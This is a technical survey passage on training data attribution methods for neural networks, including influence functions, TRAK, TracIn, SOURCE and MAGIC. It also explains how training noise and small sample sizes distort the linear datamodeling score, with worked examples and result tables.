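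Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained networks are enough to measure the LDS. The LDS depends on the subset size, the recorded output and how random seeds are handled, so values from different tests are not directly comparable.

### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, to modern machine learning. The technique uses the effect of slightly reducing an image's weight in the loss to estimate the effect of removing the image.

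Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ images, and the experimenter adds a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss of image $i$. At the new minimum the gradient of the total loss must again be zero. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^*),$$

where $\nabla L(z_i,\theta^*)$ is the gradient of the loss on image $i$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the image corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the loss on a test image changes by about

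$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta^*).$$

A positive value means that the loss would rise without the image, so the image helps.

A simple example shows how close the formula comes to the true change. The data are ten numbers that average 5, one of which is 14, and the model is the single value that minimises the average of half the squared distances to them. That value is the average, 5. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing the 14 lowers the model's value by 0.9. The value actually falls by 1, to 4. The estimate is slightly off because removing one number in ten is not a small change, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

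A neural network's Hessian is too large to store. The ResNet-9 that Chen and colleagues used has ten million weights, so its Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries and would fill about 400 terabytes. Koh and Liang's implementation uses only gradients and products of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute without storing the matrix.

The harder problem is that the derivation doesn't hold for neural networks, because it requires weights at a true minimum of the loss and a Hessian with upward curvature in every direction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that practitioners rarely train networks to convergence and that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. The usual repair is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation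 with no downward-curving directions. Koh and Liang acknowledged that the theory doesn't hold for such models, but found that the estimates could still be useful for tasks such as finding errors in a dataset. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that versions of influence functions had much lower LDS values than datamodels.

### What the repaired formula estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that influence functions often match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. They trace the mismatch to five causes:

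- The formula starts from the trained weights, whereas retraining starts from new random ones.
- Damping keeps the weights close to where they were.
- The network had not finished converging.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software solves the equations involving the Hessian only approximately.

Their reply to critics is that the formula is a good estimate of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of adjusting the finished network so that its loss on image $i$ rises while everything else changes as little as possible. In symbols, the adjusted weights minimise

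$$\frac1n\sum_j D\big(f_\theta(x_j),f_{\theta^*}(x_j)\big)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2-\frac1n L(z_i,\theta).$$

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training images, measured by $D$. The second penalises movement of the weights, and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. The last rewards a higher loss on image $i$. For small changes, the influence formula with damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix gives the solution.

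This is a fair defence for some uses. A network's response to such an adjustment can help identify a mislabelled image, even if it doesn't match the result of retraining. But the defence doesn't hold for someone who wants to know what a network would have predicted if it had never trained on the image, because the adjustment starts from weights already trained on it. Feldman and Zhang's shortcut of retraining only the last layer had the same problem.

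### EK-FAC: a compact estimate of the curvature

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps the influence formula and makes the Hessian manageable. It treats each layer separately. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one image is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ of the loss with respect to its outputs. The layer's curvature is roughly an average over images of products of these lists, and the approximation replaces the average of the products with the product of two averages:

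$$\mathbb E\left[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\right]\approx\mathbb E\left[aa^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb E\left[ss^\top\right].$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs, the left side has about 168 billion entries. The two matrices on the right have 819,200 entries in total, and inverting each one separately gives the inverse of their product.

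The approximation is exact only if the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, and it ignores interactions between layers. The eigenvalue correction uses another pass through the training data to remeasure the curvature along the directions that the two matrices define. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from this correction in their language models and used the simpler version, K-FAC.

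### TRAK: treating the network as a linear classifier

Park and colleagues took a different route. Statisticians have long had an accurate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, a linear classifier, so Park and colleagues approximate the network with one:

1. They replace the network's output near its final weights with a straight-line approximation. The network then behaves like a linear classifier whose input features for an image are the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.
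2. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers to a much shorter list $\phi$ of length $k$ and roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
3. They apply the leave-one-out formula to the compressed features.
4. They repeat this for several trained networks, average the results, and shrink small scores to zero.

In its simplified form, the score of training image $i$ for one network is

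$$\tau_i=(1-p_i)\;\phi_{\text{test}}^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label of image $i$, and $\Phi$ is the table of compressed gradients for all training images. The factor $1-p_i$ means that an image the network already fits with near certainty gets almost no influence. The matrix in the middle plays the part of the inverse Hessian, so TRAK is close to an influence function with a different estimate of the curvature.

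The full leave-one-out formula also divides by a correction for the image's own effect on the fit. In the example with ten numbers, dividing −0.9 by 1 − 0.1 gives exactly −1, the true change. With tens of thousands of images, the correction usually makes very little difference, and Park and colleagues found they could leave it out.

TRAK can reportedly match the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of datamodels on CIFAR-10 with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured an LDS of 0.32 for TRAK on a smaller task, a ResNet-9 trained to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their test used 50 retrained networks and 500 test images.

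### Which of TRAK's steps cause errors

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed these approximations one at a time. They compared two extreme cases, a test image identical to training image $i$ and a test image unrelated to the training set. Let $B$ be the length of the list of true weights, $n$ the number of training images, $d$ the number of weights, and $k$ the length of the compressed gradients. Leaving out slowly growing factors, the sizes are:

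| Quantity | Test image identical to image $i$ | Unrelated test image |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Error from the straight-line approximation | up to $B^2/n$ | up to $B/n$ |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | up to $B^2/n^{1.5}$ | up to $B/n^{1.5}$ |
| Size of the TRAK score after compression | $(B^2/n)\cdot k/d$ | $(B/n)\cdot\sqrt{k/d}$ |

The straight-line approximation can cause an error as large as the influence itself, so TRAK's scores are unreliable measures of how large an influence is. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Compression shrinks large influences more than small ones, reducing the ratio of an identical image's influence to an unrelated image's from about $B$ to about $B\sqrt{k/d}$. The two influences become hard to distinguish unless $k$ is much larger than $d/B^2$.

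Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate very influential images from unimportant ones but does not preserve the exact ranking. They checked this on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier that has only 1,800 weights, since such a model is cheap to retrain without a given image. Its inputs were 200 random combinations of the pixels, and its test accuracy was 38.68%. They took 100 training images and 100 test images, computed the true leave-one-out influence for each pair, and compared it with each stage of the approximation:

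| Stage | Test images with the correct top training image (of 100) | Overlap with the true top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line approximation | 74 | 77% |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 75 | 77% |
| Gradients compressed to 75% of their length | 68 | 58% |
| Compressed to 50% | 44 | 47% |
| Compressed to 25% | 26 | 34% |

Choosing ten of the 100 training images at random would give an overlap of 10% on average, so even the most compressed version does better than chance. But a list that gets a third of the top ten right is weak evidence of which photograph caused a prediction.

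It isn't clear how far this analysis applies to a ResNet-9. The main theorems apply only when a model has fewer weights than training images, and a ResNet-9 has about 200 times more. Practical compression also keeps far less than 25% of the ten million numbers in each gradient, and the main analysis leaves out the averaging over several networks. However, if there is one gradient per image, the gradients of 50,000 images span at most 50,000 directions, so comparing the compressed size $k$ with the full number of weights may overstate how much information compression loses.

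### Scores from untrained networks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that TRAK's scores have some predictive value even when computed from untrained networks. They computed scores from ResNet-9 networks with random weights and tested them against networks retrained on subsets of the cat and dog images. The LDS was clearly above zero and rose as they averaged over more untrained networks. Influence functions and TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products, also scored above zero, but lower than TRAK. The results were similar for small networks on MNIST. In a separate test with 10% of the labels flipped, the scores were also better than chance at identifying wrong labels.

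The gradients of an untrained network may already point in directions that would reduce the loss. This is compatible with Kirsch's finding that GraNd scores at initialisation are no better than chance for pruning, because GraNd measures only the length of one image's gradient, while TRAK compares the directions of two images' gradients. Two similar images of ships can produce similar gradients in a network with random weights, because the network processes similar pixels in similar ways.

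Part of a TRAK score reflects how similar two images are as the architecture processes them, rather than what a particular network learned. This reduces the computation the method needs, but it also makes a high score weaker evidence of why one trained network made a prediction.

### Following the training run: TracIn

Another group of methods uses the path the network took to its final weights. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which adds up how much the loss on a test image falls each time the network trains on a given image. If a step of size $\eta_t$ uses only image $i$, the fall in the test loss is approximately

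$$L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)-L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t).$$

The product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Computing it at every step takes too long, so in practice TracIn adds up the products at a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints. With a step size of 0.1 and products of 2, 1 and −0.5 at three checkpoints, the score is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25.

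The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with one image per step, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls unrealistic. CIFAR-10 recipes use hundreds or thousands of images per step and usually momentum, which carries part of each update over to later steps. Using only some checkpoints can add further error (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Unusual training images with very large gradients can also get high scores for almost every test image, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) mentions.

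TracIn also treats all the network's weights as equally informative. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) instead learned a separate importance for each group of weights, and tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on 50,000 ImageNet images. It raised the LDS from 0.11 to about 0.23 for TracIn and from 0.17 to about 0.23 for TRAK. Much of TracIn's disadvantage in that test therefore came from giving every layer the same importance.

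### SOURCE: accounting for the steps that come later

TracIn measures the immediate effect of each step and ignores what later training does to it. Suppose the network trains on the overhead ship once, at step $k$, with one image per step. If the ship had been missing, the weights after that step would have been slightly different, and every later step would have changed the size of that difference. By the end of training, the difference is approximately

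$$\Big[\prod_{t=k+1}^{T-1}\left(I-\eta_tH_t\right)\Big]\,\eta_k\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. Each bracket shows how one later step changes the difference. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies it by $1-\eta\sigma$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, only 0.5% of the difference is left after 50 steps. With $\sigma=0.01$, 95% is left. Researchers call the calculation of this whole chain unrolling.

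Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. The method reduces the computation needed for unrolled differentiation by dividing the training run into a few segments and using the average curvature and gradients in each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states the method's assumption that, within a segment, the curvature and gradients keep the same statistics and are independent of each other.

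For a segment of $K$ steps, the repeated uses of an image add up to a factor of $(1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K)/\sigma$ in a direction with curvature $\sigma$. The influence formula has $1/\sigma$ instead, which is the result of training forever. TracIn in effect has $\eta K$, because it never shrinks anything. With $\eta=0.1$ and $K=1{,}000$, the factors are:

| Curvature of the direction | TracIn | SOURCE, one segment | Influence function |
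|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 95 | 1,000 |

TracIn overstates an image's influence in directions where the loss curves sharply, and the influence function overstates it in directions where the loss is nearly flat. SOURCE nearly matches the influence function in directions where training has converged and TracIn in directions where it has not. It can also account for changes in step size and for when in training the network saw an image.

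### MAGIC: the exact derivative

MAGIC computes the derivative that the other methods approximate. Give each training image a weight $w_i$ in the loss, with 1 for normal training and 0 for removal. The loss on a test image is then a function $f(w)$ of 50,000 weights, and its derivative with respect to them is the metagradient. MAGIC calculates it by working backwards through the run:

1. It starts with the gradient of the test loss with respect to the network's final weights.
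2. It loads the network's state and the batch of images from the last training step.
3. It calculates how much the weight $w_i$ of each image in that batch affected the test loss through this step.
4. It works out how the test loss depends on the state before the step, and repeats the process for the step before.
5. It adds up the contributions of each image over all steps.

Storing every state would take a lot of memory, so the algorithm saves some of them and recomputes the others. To predict the effect of removing a set $R$ of images, MAGIC subtracts their entries from the test loss:

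$$f(w_R)\approx f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ means all weights are 1 and $w_R$ means those in $R$ are 0. One backward pass thus gives predictions for every possible set of removed images, but only for one test image.

The derivative is useful only if the training run responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and with many standard recipes it does not. *MAGIC* reports that a few hundred initial steps of ordinary training are enough to fix this, though the method then can't measure what the network learned from the images in those steps. The experimenter also fixes the seed, so the method predicts the result of one particular run, not the average over seeds.

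In this setting, *MAGIC* reports an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The test used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 50 test images, with a random 1% of the training set removed before each retraining. The existing methods were TRAK and EK-FAC. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which averages over networks and so estimates the behaviour of an average run. But MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

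Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 500 test images and ten seeds. Their ResNet-9 trained for 20 epochs and reached an average accuracy of 89.88%. For each seed, they retrained 300 networks with 1% of the images removed and 300 with 5% removed. The LDS was 0.91 for 1% and 0.78 for 5%. It falls as more images are removed because the prediction is a linear extrapolation from the full training set, and the true response is not linear. The test images and the training recipe both differed from those in *MAGIC*, and either difference could explain why the LDS for 1% is lower than 0.96.

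The high LDS also helps to explain why influence functions do badly. Their errors must come largely from how they approximate the derivative, for example by assuming that training has converged. For small removals, the linear approximation can't be the main problem, because the method with the high LDS uses one too.

### Many test images with few backward passes

For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, or three to five times as long as training the network. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC does for one image, but their running time hardly grows with the number of test images, while MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each one. MAGIC is therefore faster for up to somewhere between 20 and 100 test images. At 15 minutes each, 500 test images would take MAGIC about five days, and all 10,000 would take about 104 days.

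Chen and colleagues reduced this computation by measuring several test images together. The influences of 50,000 training images on 500 test images form a table with 500 rows, and MAGIC computes one row per backward pass through training. A pass can also start from any weighted mixture of the test images' gradients, in which case it returns the same mixture of their rows. After 50 such passes, the researcher has 50 mixtures and estimates each row as the combination of them closest to it. Finding these combinations requires an additional forward pass through training for each backward pass.

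The choice of mixtures depends on the goal. MAGE, the first method, chooses mixtures that capture as much of the table's total size as possible. Among 1,000 test images, however, the longest row was several hundred million times as long as the shortest, and the largest quarter of the rows held 99.2% of the table's total squared size. MAGE therefore reproduces the long rows much more accurately than the short ones. With 500 passes, its average relative error was 4% or less in each of the two quarters with the longest rows, and 87% or more in each of the other two. The LDS weights all test images equally, so SPELL, the second method, scales the rows to similar lengths before choosing each new mixture. It estimates the lengths from the passes it has already made.

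These are the LDS values for 500 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Method | Backward passes | 1% of images removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| One test image per pass | 50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| One test image per pass | 100 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
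| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

SPELL is the best of the methods that need less computation than MAGIC, but with a tenth of the passes it reaches only 37% of MAGIC's LDS. In a larger test with 1,000 test images, SPELL used 500 passes, half as many as MAGIC, and its LDS of about 0.70 was roughly a quarter lower. MAGE had a lower LDS than random mixtures, even though it reproduced the table as a whole more accurately. After 50 passes, its relative error was 0.49, compared with 0.62 for random mixtures.

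A researcher can tell in advance how uneven the row lengths will be. The length of a test image's gradient at the end of training takes almost no time to compute, and it had a rank correlation of 0.999 with the length of the image's row. If a few test images have much longer rows than the rest and only those images matter, MAGE is the better choice. With fewer than about a hundred test images, it may be simplest to run MAGIC on each.

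## How training noise distorts the test of an influence method

The outputs of retrained networks change with the random seed, so an influence method can score lower on the linear datamodeling score (LDS) because it fails to predict variation that does not depend on the training data. In November 2026, Vary and colleagues worked out how much this lowers the scores and how to correct for it. If a researcher trains only one CIFAR-10 network on each subset, even a perfect method typically gets an LDS below 0.5.

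The researchers trained 12,000 ResNet-9 networks, using 40 seeds on each of 300 random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. For 2,000 test images, they recorded each network's log-odds for the correct class, a quantity closely related to the margin. They also retrained two language models 8,000 times each, BERT to judge whether a sentence answers a question (the QNLI task) and GPT-2 to predict text from Wikipedia articles (the WikiText-2 dataset).

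An influence method's test score can be wrong for three reasons. The retrained networks' outputs contain training noise. The method's influence scores are noisy too, because it computes them from one or a few trained networks. Researchers also estimate the correlation from a limited number of subsets, which adds bias.

### Why training noise lowers the score

Suppose a researcher trains $R$ networks on each subset $S$ and averages their outputs on a test image. With $F(S)$ again standing for the average over all seeds and $\varepsilon$ for the training noise, the result is

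$$\bar f_R(S)=F(S)+\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon(S,\xi_r).$$

Let $g(S)$ be the method's prediction. The researcher wants the correlation $\rho$ between $g$ and $F$ across subsets, but can only calculate the correlation between $g$ and $\bar f_R$. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and noise affects these numbers as follows:

1. The covariance stays the same, because the noise averages to zero on every subset and is independent of the method's predictions.
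2. The variance of $g$ stays the same.
3. The variance of the averaged outputs rises from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. Here $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F$ between subsets (the signal) and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise, which averaging over $R$ independent runs divides by $R$.

Only the denominator grows, so the measured correlation is

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

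Statisticians call this effect attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Training on more subsets does not reduce it, because the formula depends only on $\lambda$ and the number of seeds.

On CIFAR-10 the median $\lambda$ over the test images was 3.43, so the choice of seed caused more than three times as much variance as the choice of which half of the data to train on. The median was 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT. For a method with a true correlation of 0.50, the formula gives these measured values:

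| Networks per subset | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | WikiText-2, GPT-2 | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The language models probably have less noise because every run starts from the same pretrained weights, while each ResNet-9 starts from new random ones. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that starting weights matter more than the order of the data. They trained small convolutional networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images and tested whether the leave-one-out effect of each training image on each test image stood out from the noise. The average p-value was 0.692 when the starting weights varied and 0.487 when only the batches did. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one measured if the true effect were zero, in which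 case it averages about 0.5. Most pairs of images therefore looked like noise, though a few had clear effects.

For any one test image, attenuation shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it does not usually change which method looks better. But it makes each method look less accurate than it is. Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels had a rank correlation of 0.32 with what seem to have been single networks trained on half of CIFAR-10. If those networks were about as noisy as the ones here, a perfect datamodel would have scored about 0.46, and their datamodels' true correlation was roughly 0.7.

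Attenuation is also easy to miss. Park and colleagues based their estimate that 100 to 500 networks are enough on how quickly the average score settles, but with few seeds per subset it settles on the attenuated value. *dattri* (2024), a software library for influence methods, reports error bars for the LDS on MNIST and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. These error bars are mostly small and come from repeating the test with five seeds for the method or five sets of subsets. Every repetition has the same attenuation, so the error bars can be small even when the score is far from the true correlation.

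### Subtracting the noise

The simplest remedy is to train more networks per subset, but with a fixed budget this leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. If the budget is $N$ networks in total, Vary and colleagues show that the error is on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac RN}+\frac\lambda R .$$

The first term grows with the number of seeds and the second shrinks. With the number of seeds that best balances the two, the error falls in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many networks.

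Their correction estimates the noise and subtracts it:

1. Train at least two networks on each subset.
2. For each subset, calculate the variance of the outputs between seeds, and average these variances over all subsets. The result estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
3. Calculate the variance of the averaged outputs between subsets and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from it. The remainder estimates $\sigma_F^2$.
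4. Calculate the correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

Suppose each subset has two networks, the average variance between seeds is 3.4, and the variance of the averaged outputs is 2.7. Averaging two networks halves the seed variance to 1.7, so the signal variance is 2.7 − 1.7 = 1.0. Correcting for the noise raises a measured correlation of 0.30 to 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0) ≈ 0.49. Two runs give a rough variance for any one subset, but the average over hundreds of subsets is much more precise. The error falls in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes only four times as many networks.

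To test the correction, Vary and colleagues calculated a reference score from half of the seeds and the estimates from the other half. On CIFAR-10, corrected scores from two seeds per subset were much less biased than ordinary scores from 20.

Dividing by an estimated signal variance close to zero would produce an enormous correlation, so the correction never uses a value below a quarter of the observed variance. This leaves some attenuation when $\lambda/R$ is above 3, which with two seeds means a $\lambda$ above 6. Since 3.43 is only the median $\lambda$, the correction is probably incomplete for some CIFAR-10 test images.

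The derivation uses the Pearson correlation, but the LDS is a rank correlation. They convert one to the other with a formula that is exact when predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution:

$$\rho_{\text{rank}}=\frac6\pi\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right).$$

Under a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48. The language models' outputs were not quite normally distributed, but over 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs, the average scores stayed within 0.006 of the values expected under normality.

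Corrected scores are not comparable with most older published scores, which are still attenuated by noise from a fixed number of training seeds, often five. A new method with a corrected score would look better than an equally good old one. To compare it with five-seed scores, a researcher can restore the attenuation by dividing the corrected correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$. With two seeds per subset, this reproduced the five-seed score as accurately as training all five, using about a half to a fifth as many networks.

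### Noise in the method's own scores

An influence method's scores also change from run to run because they depend on which trained network the method starts from, and TRAK and EK-FAC add randomness of their own. Researchers often average the scores from several networks to reduce this noise. The effect on the correlation has the same form as before, with the number of averaged sets of scores $E$ in place of $R$ and the method's noise-to-signal ratio $c$ in place of $\lambda$.

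A researcher who calculates TRAK scores from one network really does have noisy scores, and a low LDS describes them correctly. The formula is still useful for predicting how much averaging would help. If $K$ sets of scores give a correlation of $\rho_K$, then $E$ sets should give about

$$\rho_E\approx\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

For example, if $c$ is 2 and the average of two sets of scores gives 0.25, the average of twenty should give about 0.34. Vary and colleagues predicted the results for larger averages this way, and on CIFAR-10 their predictions were within 0.008 of the measured values. Two sets were enough to make the prediction for most methods, but TRAK with a single network per set needed five because its scores were so noisy.

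Published comparisons can therefore favour a method just because the researchers averaged it over more networks. If researchers report $c$ for both methods, readers can compare them at the same number of networks.

### Too few subsets

Even without any noise, a rank correlation from a small number of subsets is too low on average. To calculate it, the researcher ranks the subsets by predicted output and by actual output and multiplies each subset's two ranks. A rank is a count of comparisons with other subsets, so each product of ranks contains many pairs of comparisons. In most pairs the two comparisons involve different subsets. In a few they involve the same one, and these measure a different quantity, Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs of subsets that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For $M$ subsets, the average result is

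$$\frac{(M-2)\,\rho_{\text{rank}}+3\tau}{M+1}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is usually closer to zero than the rank correlation, so it lowers the result. With normally distributed data and a true rank correlation of 0.48, $\tau$ is 0.33. In that case, the result is too low by about 0.09 with four subsets, 0.014 with 32 and 0.005 with 96.

These errors look small, but averaging over 2,000 test images removes most of the random error and none of the bias. In Vary and colleagues' tests, bias was the main error. The remedy, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, is to calculate $\tau$ from the same data and solve for the true correlation:

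$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho_{\text{rank}}-3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

The correction needs no extra networks. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected estimate from 96. With four subsets, the corrected estimate's typical error was 3.2% of the score from all 300. The gains were similar for EK-FAC and SOURCE, and for a small network on MNIST.

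### One network or the average network

These corrections assume that the method should predict the average output over seeds. MAGIC instead predicts the output of one run with a fixed seed, a task *MAGIC* calls single-model data attribution. The output includes that run's training noise, but the method has access to the same run and can predict the noise.

The first step of the attenuation argument fails here because the noise is not independent of the predictions made by the method. It can therefore score higher than any method that predicts only the average could.

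The test also removes only 1% of the training images, whereas Park and colleagues and Vary and colleagues removed half. If the images' effects add up as in a linear datamodel with weights $\theta_i$, the variance of $F$ between random subsets that keep a share $\alpha$ of the images is approximately

$$\sigma_F^2\approx\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average weight. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.25 when half of the images are missing and 0.0099 when 1% are, so the signal variance is about 25 times smaller. For leaving out a single image it is 12,500 times smaller. Starting from the CIFAR-10 median of 3.43, and assuming that the noise and the images' effects stay the same, this gives a rough idea of how hard each test is when the seeds vary:

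| Images removed | $\lambda$ | Highest possible correlation, one run per subset | Runs per subset needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.43 | 0.48 | 15 |
| 1% | about 87 | 0.11 | about 370 |
| One image | about 43,000 | 0.005 | about 180,000 |

MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 with 1% removed is possible only because the seed is fixed. TRAK and EK-FAC scored 0.25 in the same test, which is above the limit in the table. Runs with the same seed probably share much of their noise, and shared noise does not affect a correlation between subsets. Still, part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 must come from noise that a method predicting the average network cannot capture. A TRAK score from half-size subsets with five seeds each and a MAGIC score from 1% removals with one seed therefore measure different things, and comparing them does not show which method is better.

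The single-network test is more useful for explaining why a particular classifier mislabelled a photograph. The average is better for predicting what a newly trained network would do, and memorisation scores also use it.

If training is as sensitive to tiny changes as Summers and Dinneen found, there is no useful answer to how removing one image would change a single network. Removing an image would have much the same effect as changing the seed, whichever image it was. MAGIC avoids this problem by starting with some steps of ordinary training, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that the sensitivity fades quickly.

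*MAGIC* points out that a method that perfectly predicts a single network could also predict the average network, by averaging its predictions over many seeds, but a method that perfectly predicts the average could not predict a single network. This averaging would multiply MAGIC's computation by the number of seeds, and it would not make the method's linear extrapolation accurate for half-size subsets.

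### Different questions, different rankings

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that influence methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities. They define each quantity by three choices: the output to explain, the change to the training data, and how the network adjusts to that change. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) likewise recommends separating the quantity a method is meant to estimate from the approximation it uses.

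In September 2026, Li and colleagues changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of training images. They used a linear classifier on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, because the classifier's loss has a single minimum and they could calculate the effects almost exactly. To check the results on a neural network, they trained one with two convolutional layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and ranked 500 training images for each of 500 test images. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

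| Comparison | FashionMNIST, linear classifier | CIFAR-10, small network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or margin as the output | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Loss or the raw score of the correct class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Removing an image or giving it extra weight | 0.98 to 0.77 | −0.05 and 0.06 |
| One training step or five | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| One training step or training to the new minimum | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The ranges in the third row come from different amounts of extra weight. The last row compares the kind of effect TracIn adds up with the kind influence functions estimate. The rankings were almost unrelated on both datasets, so these two families of methods would disagree even without approximation errors.

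The CIFAR-10 result for removal and extra weight is less convincing. The two changes gave influences of the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the image pairs, whereas unrelated effects would agree about half the time. Li and colleagues removed an image by continuing to train the finished network without it. If the network had not fully converged, further training would shift its outputs whichever change they made. They reversed the sign for removals, so the same shift would count as positive influence in one case and negative in the other. The linear classifier had reached its minimum, so it did not have this problem. Its rankings under the two changes nearly matched for small extra weights and differed more for larger ones.

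The choice of output also affected how well influence methods found harmful training images. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them with wrong labels, and used 5,000 correctly labelled images to find the training images that did the most harm. Of the 10% that TracIn ranked as most harmful, 54% had wrong labels when the output was the loss and 83% when it was the raw score of the correct class. Removing these images and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.06 points with the loss and 3.20 points with the raw score. For a version of influence functions, the share with wrong labels was 49% with the raw score, 65% with the loss and 78% with the margin. Influence functions therefore found more wrong labels than TracIn when both used the loss, but TracIn found more when each method used its best output.

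### The spread between runs as part of the answer

Averaging over seeds can hide important differences in how removing an image affects individual runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two harmful training images. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. The average effect is 0.1 points for both. Someone who will retrain once should remove the first image, while someone who will train many networks and keep the best should remove the second.

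One method defines influence as how easily a statistical test can distinguish networks trained with an image from networks trained without it, which is close to what a membership inference attack does. Its algorithm estimates this from the individual steps of one training run. On MNIST, the order of the data affected its rankings much less than those of influence functions, TracIn and TRAK.

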